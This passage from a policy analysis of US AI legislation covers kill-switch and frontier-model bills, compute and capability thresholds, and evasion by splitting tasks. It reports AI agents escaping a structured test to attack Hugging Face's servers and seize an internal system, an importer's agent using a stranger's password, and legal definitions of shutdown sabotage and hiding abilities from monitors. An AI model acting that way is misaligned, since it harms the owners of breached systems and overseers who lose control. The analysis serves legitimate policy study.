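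| AI Kill Switch Act | System whose computing cost more than $100 million to develop | A company that sells access to it and earns at least $500 million a year from it | Be able to shut it down; report incidents within 15 days; obey emergency orders | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking an order | Pending; lapses in January 2027 |

The state bills that followed SB 1047 kept its computing threshold, written safety plan and incident reports. SB 53 and Utah's bill also kept its whistleblower protections, but the RAISE Act did not. All of them dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and SB 53 also dropped the shutdown duty, the annual audit and the checks on cloud customers. SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish its own rules and follow them, so it does little to constrain a company that fully complies with weak rules.

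The dollar thresholds also changed from the cost of the model in SB 1047 to the revenue of the company in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which moves them towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. A revenue threshold protects start-ups more reliably, but it also leaves out a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer must have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money on agents it used only internally would not be large, so it would have to report serious incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by making either revenue or spending sufficient.

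In Congress, the FRONTIER Act restores the annual audit for large developers that California gave up, and the Kill Switch Act restores the shutdown duty that it also gave up. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if he finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order lasts up to about 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable.

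That bill combines several kinds of trigger. The amount of computation a developer uses brings it under the bill, and company size determines how much it must routinely do. The Secretary can stop a particular model by making a finding about its risk. A person can go to prison, for up to ten years, only for wilfully breaking an order. The bill therefore uses intent where prosecutors can most easily prove it, because a manager who ignores a written order they have received can hardly claim not to have known about it.

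The FRONTIER Act is less flexible than SB 1047 in one respect, because officials may raise its thresholds but not lower them. They therefore could not extend the Act to the small, specialised models that worried Newsom.

### A kill switch for released models

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Lieu's office justifies the bill by citing the change from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) links it to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, so the attack may have sped up the bill but can't have inspired that draft.

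This may explain why the bill applies so poorly to the attack. It covers a company only if the company operates a covered system, makes "such technology" available to others, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase refers to one particular system, the bill doesn't apply to the research model that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on, because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone. It also wouldn't apply to a model released this year until that model had a full year of revenue. If the phrase refers to costly AI systems in general, the bill covers OpenAI because of its other products, and the company's duties could then extend to the research model. The second reading makes more sense, but the text allows both.

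The other obstacle is the definition of a "covered incident". The term covers cases where a system sabotages its own shutdown, conceals its abilities from monitors, or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, but only when this happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test. OpenAI could therefore argue that nothing they did was a covered incident, that it had no duty to report the attack, and that the government had no power to issue an order.

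The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because a company that deliberately provokes bad behaviour in a sealed test shouldn't have to report each time it succeeds. Congress could keep the exclusion but specify that it ends as soon as the system acts on a computer outside the test.

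The Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control provision applies when the developer or operator did not intend what the system was pursuing, whereas hacking law applies when a person intended the break-in. The fact that nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents inside Hugging Face would therefore be the company's best defence under the CFAA but the government's best evidence under this bill. An intent-based offence and a loss-of-control rule could complement each other well, because the offence would cover people who order attacks and the rule would cover attacks that nobody ordered.

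Even with better definitions, the bill's emergency power would have come too late. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred, and the agents lost access to Hugging Face a week before OpenAI knew whose agents they were. OpenAI could already switch off its own tests, and did so on 5 July before restarting them two days later. But it did not understand what the agents were doing, and a kill switch doesn't provide that understanding.

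Other frontier-model rules treat the same events differently. SB 53 was already in force in July, but it generally makes loss of control reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and no one was killed or injured. California could still examine whether OpenAI had followed its own published framework. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as an incident without requiring injury or excluding tests. The bill would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe it had lost control. OpenAI had such reason by 20 July at the latest, and arguably by 5 July, when staff found agents in control of an internal system.

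SB 1047 would probably also have covered the attack, if the models had exceeded its thresholds. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The assessment it required before release didn't apply to evaluations, but its duties on security, shutdown and reasonable care began before training. The 2024 bill may have been better suited to the attack, the main AI accident of 2026, than the bill introduced ten days afterward.

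### Models for Washington, uses for the states

In 2024 the debate over whether to regulate models or their uses was about which kind of law works better, but by 2026 it was also about which government has the authority to pass such laws.

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone can't displace a state statute, so Trump also directed officials to draft a legislative recommendation for Congress. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, recommending that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud. The proposal closely resembles Perault's argument about the hammer, except that it would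 bind the states.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the distinction into a draft statute, the 269-page Great American AI Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states their general laws and their authority over anything from deployment onwards. People could also have kept suing under the common law, including for negligence, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

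In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, said she wanted to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled.

The patchwork argument is stronger for models than for uses. A company trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rule on training would in practice apply everywhere. Ohio and Utah can have different rules on AI in hiring without any company retraining a model. But there wasn't much of a patchwork in June, because California and New York used the same computing threshold and revenue figure. Hendrix cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper, who said the federal draft appeared to draw on frontier-model laws from California, New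 York and Illinois.

The boundary would also be hard to apply to agents. Suppose a state wants to stop agents from using passwords they come across. It could require businesses to make their agents ask a person before logging in anywhere new, and that rule would survive because it regulates use. Requiring developers to train agents to refuse such passwords might work better, because developers know how to restrain an agent and the businesses using it don't. But that rule would not survive, because it regulates development. If the state instead required every agent sold there to refuse such passwords, a court would have to decide whether the rule regulated use or development.

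An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall almost entirely under federal authority, since the research model was never deployed. A state could still apply its ordinary hacking and negligence laws, despite their difficulties over intent and reasonable care, but it couldn't pass a law specifically about how laboratories contain models during tests. If Congress preempted state rules on development and then made only weak ones of its own, few capability-based triggers would remain at any level of government.

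The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would instead override state requirements on developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, the published text sets no expiry date for this. It would displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist largely of such requirements. Read literally, though, it wouldn't displace a state law that required a shutdown switch or banned the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, since those rules fall outside the three areas. The bill might therefore permit a law like SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, while overriding much of the milder SB 53. Developers would contest that reading, and could point out that the bill expressly protects state rules on use only if these put no substantive obligations on developers. That suggests its sponsors wanted to leave the regulation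 of development to Congress.

### Congress after the election

None of these bills had much chance of passing before the November elections. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had one working week left before its break and that Speaker Mike Johnson didn't want to rush. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar still planned to propose a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which they defined partly as a system able to match or exceed human cognitive performance. This is a purely capability-based trigger, but it doesn't specify which human or which tasks a regulator would use for comparison.

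Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

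Under the July text, preemption made federal rules on transparency, audits and reporting the most that any state could demand of a developer. The rewrite would make them the minimum, so California could again require more. The distinction between regulating models and regulating uses would matter much less in those areas, since states could exceed the federal rules for either. Developers would lose the single national standard that had made federal regulation attractive to many of them, which may be why Obernolte has held back.

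Trahan will have to introduce her version in the new Congress. President Trump will still be in office, and in September he dismissed calls from the heads of AI companies to slow down. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 if every member votes, so a bill that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes.

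## How well capability triggers pick out dangerous systems

Any bill on frontier models that Congress takes up in 2027 will have to define which models it covers. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it did this badly. No known measure separates dangerous models from harmless ones perfectly, so a legislature has to decide whether it would rather cover some harmless models or miss some dangerous ones.

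### Two kinds of error

A capability-based trigger can cover a harmless model, whose developer then pays for precautions that protect nobody, or it can miss a dangerous one. Lawyers call a rule overbroad if it covers many harmless cases and underinclusive if it misses many dangerous ones.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 30 models, 7 dangerous and 23 harmless, and misses the other 3 dangerous ones. The table compares this threshold with a higher and a lower one. All the numbers are invented.

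| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 12 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Original | 30 | 7 | 23 | 3 |
| Lower | 60 | 9 | 51 | 1 |

The original threshold covers 70% of the dangerous models and leaves 88% of the harmless ones alone, but 77% of the models above it are harmless. This is because harmless models are so much more common that even the 12% above the threshold outnumber the dangerous ones. A supporter could accurately cite the first two figures, and a critic the third.

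Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. The lower threshold covers 30 more models to catch 2 more dangerous ones. If the law requires a $1 million assessment of each model, that comes to $15 million for each extra dangerous model. This is worth paying if each such model has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of damage that the assessment would prevent, since the expected damage is $50 million. If the chance is 1%, the expected damage is only $5 million, which is less than the $15 million cost.

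The best threshold therefore depends on the duty it triggers as well as the danger. A low threshold suits a duty to notify a regulator, because notifying takes little effort, but a ban on release needs a much higher one.

A real regulator could count the models above the threshold, but it wouldn't know how many dangerous ones it had missed. Developers of models above the threshold would complain if they thought the law treated them unfairly, but nobody would complain about a dangerous model below it until the model did harm. A regulator that listened mainly to complaints would therefore probably set the threshold too high.

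### Compute as a first filter

The main arguments about compute thresholds date from 2024, when the thresholds were new. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also pointed out that neither the American nor the European rules included a justification for their thresholds, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

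Her examples compare the models' sizes, though, and training compute also depends on the amount of training text. A small model trained on a lot of text may have used more compute than its size suggests. Her broader point still holds, because she also cites evidence that better data and training methods reduce the compute a developer needs.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agreed that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They described a chain in which more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk. Each imperfect link weakens the relationship between compute and risk. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5.

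They still recommended compute as an "initial filter", partly because a cloud company can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Under their proposal, crossing the threshold would lead to notification and testing, and the test results would mostly determine which safeguards the developer needed.

Much of Hooker's criticism is about using compute to measure how dangerous a model is, whereas Heim and Koessler use it as a first filter. But her point about small models also applies to a first filter, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the tests that would reveal the danger.

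Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only *pre-training* compute has not held up well. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Later training usually added about 1% more compute, so leaving it out made little difference. But by July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that later training made up 10 to 20% of the total and expected its share to grow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

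Whether a law applies can now depend on which computation is counted. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ operations on pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ on later training, the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ only if both stages count. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests that both do.

### The same ability for less compute

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations is:

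years = log 10 ÷ log r

Estimates of r differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three to four. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about six. They combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. To measure how much extra compute raised capability, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe. They attributed the remaining improvement to better methods.

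MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, 16× or 60× per year depending on how one averages the data. It measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability, and it includes improvements in later training.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
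| Lower estimates | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months |

MIRI's measure is the most relevant to a legal threshold, because the risk the law has to address is that somebody will cheaply reproduce a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. It is also very uncertain. The post's forecast for the following year is a gain of about 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from 1, which means no gain, to 50.

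The gains are also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Very small models gained far less from such advances than large ones. A statute that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage every year would therefore be wrong in most years, even if that percentage were the right average.

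Efficiency gains can push dangerous models below a fixed compute threshold, while cheaper chips and larger budgets lift more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. It warns that these numbers could strain regulators and burden more and more developers.

But a long list of covered models doesn't prove that a law is overbroad. If a dangerous ability needed 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and only 10²⁵ in 2028, most of those 165 models might have it. The regulator would then need more staff, and raising the threshold would be a mistake.

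### Computation and tools added after training

Developers and users can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that multiplying the compute a model uses at run time by 10 improves it about as much as multiplying its training compute by 10⁰·⁷, or roughly 5.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual computation for a task. Those four factors of 10 at run time are equivalent to 4 × 0.7, or 2.8, factors of 10 in training. The model therefore performs like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ operations, above both the European and the American thresholds.

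Ord notes two limits on the gains from extra run-time compute. It helps most on tasks that reward long, methodical work and have answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques also stop helping after a point, although OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

Cost also limits how much computation an attacker can use. If an ordinary attempt at a task costs 10 cents, an attempt with 10,000 times the computation costs about $1,000. A criminal gang might pay that to break into one bank, but not for each of a million fraudulent emails. A training threshold is therefore more likely to miss the danger a model poses through a few valuable attacks than through cheap mass fraud.

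*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary code, none of which counts run-time compute. Ansari concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful for identifying models that may be highly capable but aren't enough by themselves.

A legislature could add run-time compute to the count, but Ord points out that the trigger would then depend on how people use the model. A developer couldn't know before release whether the law applied. Ord's alternative is a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ operations for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation. He admits that this would make the law more complicated and its boundaries less clear. It might also cover far more models than intended. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that nearly all the frontier companies had copied OpenAI's reasoning method by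 mid-2025, so the lower threshold could soon apply to almost every new model.

Goemans and colleagues extend the argument to everything that people add to a model. They call improvements that don't come from the underlying model "non-model gains" and divide them into three groups:

- *Inference gain* comes from more computation at run time. With a new technique of this sort, an open model of only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
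- *Systems gain* comes from tools, instructions and other software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
- *Asset gain* comes from restricted resources that the developer never had, such as a government's undisclosed list of software flaws.

Copying a good set of tools and instructions costs far less than training a frontier model, so a developer that tests its model before release can't anticipate everything others will build with it. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing after release, and that companies whose additions make a model much more dangerous take some responsibility for the added danger.

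Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on part of the burden. But they want rules on models to continue, and they accept that most products built on a model don't make it more dangerous. They also discuss the main objection, that the best results still come from adding tools to the best models. Big Sleep supports that objection. If the objection holds, a training threshold would still identify the systems that can do the most harm, but it would miss a growing number of weaker ones that can do enough harm to matter.

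### What a score measures

Testing a model directly avoids the problems of a proxy, but the result depends on the test set-up. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model keeps in view. A law that covered models scoring above 80% would have covered Astra only with the second set-up.

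Tests of hacking or biology have the same weakness as ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't test for anything dangerous. As Ho and colleagues note, scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of run-time compute. A statute would therefore have to specify the set-up as well as the score. Using the same software for every model makes the comparison fair to developers, but a safety rule should be based more on the best result a user could get, since an attacker will choose whatever set-up works.

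Goemans and colleagues define a model's best result as what somebody with given resources could get from it in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. A regulator might specify five skilled programmers with $100,000 and three months. This gives testers a definite task, but it makes the test slow and expensive, and the regulator also has to justify the team size, budget and time limit.

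Some tests are also too easy to support the threshold a legislature wants. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks could still support a legal threshold of 8 hours, because a model that clearly exceeds 16 hours also exceeds 8, but they could not reliably show whether a model had passed a threshold of 40 hours.

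Chance is most likely to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold when its true capability is close to that threshold. Suppose the law covers any model that can complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and one model has a true success rate of 55%. On a test of 100 tasks, it will score below 50%, and so be wrongly exempted, about one time in seven. With 1,000 tasks, this would happen less than one time in a thousand. But a test of that size may be too expensive if each task takes an agent several hours and experts have to design them all.

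Instead of setting exact scores, a legislature could leave the decision to judgement, for example by an expert panel. In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht argued that this would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them, while a precise test would give them a target to manipulate. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to measure AI well enough for a law that takes effect when a model reaches a certain capability.

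OpenAI's experience with Astra partly answers him. The company's definition of a Critical model refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number, but OpenAI still applied it by treating its own doubt as enough reason to start precautions. A company that faced fines and a rival's lawyers might interpret "many" less cautiously. A statute could copy OpenAI's treatment of doubt by requiring precautions whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability. The law would then miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones.

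### Ordinary agents and autonomy tests

An autonomy trigger also covers too many systems, because customers want autonomy. An agent that stops for approval every few minutes doesn't save its user much work. If a legislature imposed safety duties on everything that fits the AI AGENT Act's definition of an agent, those duties would cover most of the agents that offices and programmers use.

A narrower test could look at how long an agent works alone, whether it acts on other people's computers, or whether it can break into them. Five invented agents would give these results:

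| Agent | Works alone for eight hours | Acts on outside computers without approval | Can break into well-protected computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office agent that books travel | No | Yes | No |
| A coding agent that rewrites a company's software overnight | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| A security agent that searches its owner's software for flaws | Yes | No | Yes |
| The importer's agent, which used a stranger's password | No | Yes | No |
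| A criminal's hacking agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The working-time test covers the coding agent but misses the importer's agent. The hacking test is more closely related to danger, but it covers the security agent, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. A better test of hacking skill wouldn't solve this, because the two agents differ in who runs them and what they are for, which an intent-based trigger would take into account.

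A trigger that required all three conditions would cover only the criminal's agent. It would exclude every harmless agent in the table, but also the importer's agent. The importer's agent has the same results as the travel agent in every column, although only the importer's agent has broken into a computer. The two differ in how they behave when they find a password, and a legislature would have to test for that propensity directly.

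Autonomy can still be a useful trigger for light duties. If the only duty is to keep a log of what the agent does, covering the travel agent is a small burden, and the log might contain evidence of a break-in. But requiring a licence to sell any agent that acts on outside computers would be far too broad.

### Categories of use

Use-based rules may cover harmless activity, just as their supporters often complain that capability-based triggers cover harmless models. The Texas bill HB 1709 might have applied to a firm that advertised a vacancy on social media and, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, to one that used a language model to help write the job description. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed bills with the same basic framework.

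Suppose, again with invented numbers, that employers in one state use AI 10,000 times a year in hiring, and 100 of those uses unlawfully discriminate. A category as broad as the Texas bill's would cover all 10,000 uses, including 9,900 harmless ones. A narrower rule, for software that makes the final decision, might cover 500 uses, of which 60 are discriminatory. It would cover only 440 harmless uses but miss 40 discriminatory ones. So a legislature faces the same tradeoff between covering harmless cases and missing harmful ones whether it regulates uses or models.

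In these examples, 99% of the cases in the broad hiring category are harmless, compared with 77% of the models above the original compute threshold. The percentages alone are misleading because an assessment of a hiring tool should cost much less than one of a frontier model. The 9,900 unnecessary hiring assessments cost $19.8 million at $2,000 each, and the 23 unnecessary model assessments cost $23 million at $1 million each. The totals are similar, but the hiring rule spreads the cost among thousands of employers, rather than among a few developers as the model rule does.

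Some categories of use pick out dangerous systems much more precisely. Almost any software that sets radiotherapy doses could hurt a patient, so a rule on it would cover few harmless products. For frontier AI, missing a dangerous system is a more serious error than covering a harmless one, and a rule based on a list of risky uses misses any danger that nobody listed. Such a list would probably not have included collecting delivery times, as the importer's agent was doing, or taking a test, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing.

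Conduct-based rules are the least overbroad because they mostly affect people who have done something wrong. But they can't identify a dangerous system before someone misuses it or it causes harm on its own.

### Presumptions, second tests and moving thresholds

Legislators have three main ways to reduce these errors. The simplest is a *rebuttable presumption* like the one in the EU's AI Act, which a developer can overturn with evidence about its model. In the example of 200 models, the developers of the 23 harmless models above the original threshold could each apply for an exemption. Only those who applied would pay for the extra tests.

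But it is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, so a careful regulator might refuse many of these requests. A presumption also doesn't cover the 3 dangerous models below the threshold. The European Commission can designate smaller models, which partly solves this problem, but it needs some reason to look at them first.

Heim and Koessler propose a two-stage test. A low compute threshold selects models, and a capability test then determines which of them need strict safeguards. Suppose the threshold selects 60 models, 9 of them dangerous, and the capability test flags 8 of the 9 dangerous models and 5 of the 51 harmless ones.

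| Method | Harmless models under strict duties | Dangerous models missed | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original compute threshold alone | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Lower threshold, then a good test | 5 | 2 | 60 |
| Lower threshold, then a poor test | 5 | 5 | 60 |

A good test reduces both errors, which moving a single threshold can't do. This requires 60 capability tests, 51 of them on harmless models. In the last row, the test identifies only 5 of the 9 dangerous models, perhaps because the testers gave them too little run-time compute or the wrong tools. The law then misses more dangerous models than the original threshold did alone, and developers still pay for every test.

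A two-stage law also needs rules for the period when a model is being tested. Heim and Koessler would allow a regulator to require a few precautions, such as strong security, as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold. The developer could drop them if the tests show they aren't necessary. Developers of harmless models would lose some time and money to these precautions, but without them somebody could steal a dangerous model before the tests were finished.

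The third remedy is to revise the threshold as the technology changes. Heim and Koessler say more efficient training is a reason to lower it, because less compute then produces the same abilities. Evidence that the covered models are harmless, or that society has become better at defending itself, is a reason to raise it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold to reflect such developments. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its thresholds, so they couldn't lower them even if, within two years, training a model with a dangerous ability took only 10²⁵ operations.

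Revising the threshold makes the law less predictable. A company planning a training run for next year can't be sure which rules will apply when the run finishes. Whoever has the power to revise the threshold will also face lobbying from both sides.

An automatic rule for setting the threshold would leave less room for lobbying. Hooker proposes setting it at a percentile of the models released each year and combining it with an index of several measures, so that the law doesn't rely on compute alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition covers the tools around a model and doesn't require an estimate of training efficiency.

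Both rules compare models with each other, though, and a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. A rule for the top 5% would cover 10 of the 200 models whether 2 of them were dangerous or 50. A model that can break into hospital networks keeps that ability as it ages, but it would no longer count as frontier AI once it was more than a year behind the best. Excluding it would be safe only if the hospitals had repaired their defences by then.

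## Ways around both triggers: divided tasks and models below the threshold

A compute threshold misses some dangerous models even when nobody is trying to avoid it. People can also avoid it on purpose by working with a model below it. They can make an intent-based trigger hard to apply by dividing a harmful project into parts that each look innocent.

### A fraud in four requests

Suppose a swindler wants to sell shares in a fund that doesn't exist. He asks one AI agent for a logo, another for a welcome letter to investors, another for a payment page and another for a list of recently retired dentists. An honest fund manager might ask for all four, and no single request shows a bad purpose. A model below the capability threshold can handle each of them. Neither an intent-based nor a capability-based trigger is therefore likely to catch the fraud before an investor loses money.

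The swindler is just as guilty when he divides the work, since he intends fraud throughout. Dividing it mainly removes evidence. If he had asked one agent to set up a fake fund, the agent might have refused, and its developer would have had a record of the request.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can do harmful work by combining models that each seem safe, even if none of the models would do that work alone. Krook cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which Chinese hackers misused its Claude model against about thirty targets and succeeded against a few.

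### When nobody is hiding anything

People usually divide tasks among agents for legitimate reasons. Developers often have one agent plan a job and give parts of it to sub-agents, because several agents can finish sooner and each has less information to keep track of.

Suppose the furniture importer's planning agent asks its sub-agents only for delivery times. One sub-agent searches the web for anything useful about the supplier and saves the password in a shared file. A second collects the delivery times, using whatever login details are in the file, and a third builds the table. The first sub-agent never uses the password it found, and the second has no information about where the password came from.

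The supplier has suffered the same break-in as before, but a court looking for knowledge or intent would find less of it in any one component. Some American courts add together what a company's employees knew, and they could try the same with sub-agents. That would show what the software as a whole had recorded, but nobody at the importer would have known any more.

Some teams of agents can see the whole task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed the attack on a shared message board, which gave investigators an unusually good record. But a law that treated dividing a task as suspicious in itself would cover a large share of ordinary agent products. The swindler and the importer need different rules, and older law offers much more precedent for dealing with the swindler.

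### Cash deposits

An American bank must report a cash deposit of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Someone with $27,000 might try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes this a crime if they do it "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rule, even if they earned the money honestly. It also covers anyone who assists. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the deposits are part of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

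In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was itself illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

A legislature could copy this offence and punish anyone who divides AI work, or chooses a model below a threshold, to evade a safety rule. However, staying below a threshold is often what the legislature wanted. A start-up that stops training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations to avoid a 10²⁶ threshold has really built a smaller model, and prosecuting it for that would be odd. The offence would make more sense against a developer that trains one large model and reports it as two small ones. It wouldn't apply to the importer, because the importer wasn't evading anything.

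Banking law also has aggregation rules, which don't depend on the customer's purpose. Under Treasury regulations, a bank must treat several cash deposits as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Similarly, the U.S. Code requires a bank selling money orders or travellers' cheques to verify the buyer's identity when a "group of such contemporaneous transactions" involves $3,000 or more in cash.

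These rules work because one bank can see the deposits and add them together, so two deposits of $9,000 count as $18,000. AI agents can supply a comparable record of requests, often a better one than human employees would, if a single company runs them all and keeps their logs. But requests for a logo and a welcome letter can't be summed. Somebody has to interpret the swindler's four requests together and guess their purpose, and an honest fund manager's requests would look the same.

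### Accomplices and unwitting helpers

When people divide a crime among themselves, prosecutors usually charge them with conspiracy. They must prove that at least two people agreed to commit a crime and, under the general federal statute, that one of them took some step towards it. A member needn't know every detail. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of salesmen who didn't know who owned the whisky they were illegally selling, because they knew the essential nature of the plan.

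Conspiracy law works well against a gang whose members each know only part of the plan. It doesn't apply to a swindler who works only with software agents, because he hasn't agreed with another person. He also has no accomplices who could testify against him, so the agents' logs become much more important.

A company that supplies the agents could in theory join a customer's conspiracy, and two older Supreme Court cases suggest when. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court refused to treat suppliers of sugar and yeast as conspirators merely because they knew their customers were making illegal spirits. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had kept selling a doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully use. The Court distinguished morphine from sugar partly by its "inherent capacity for harm", so a product's capabilities affected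 what a jury might infer about the seller's intent.

A company that sold a powerful hacking agent might be closer to the morphine seller than to the sugar seller. But the drug company had all the doctor's orders in its own books. If the doctor had bought a little from each of twenty firms, probably none would have had reason to suspect him. Similarly, if a customer divides a project among several AI providers, probably none of them will have reason to suspect the customer.

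The doctrine of the innocent agent, which the court applied in the poisoned apple case, is more useful against the swindler, because he knowingly set the crime in motion. Krook applies the doctrine to projects whose parts are all lawful, and adds that a hired person who suspects the truth and avoids asking may still be guilty. Federal law also punishes a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had done it himself. None of these rules requires the helper to have a mind. In the importer's case, though, tracing responsibility upwards from the sub-agents leads to nobody who knew about the break-in.

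| Legal tool | What it needs | The swindler | The importer |
|---|---|---|---|
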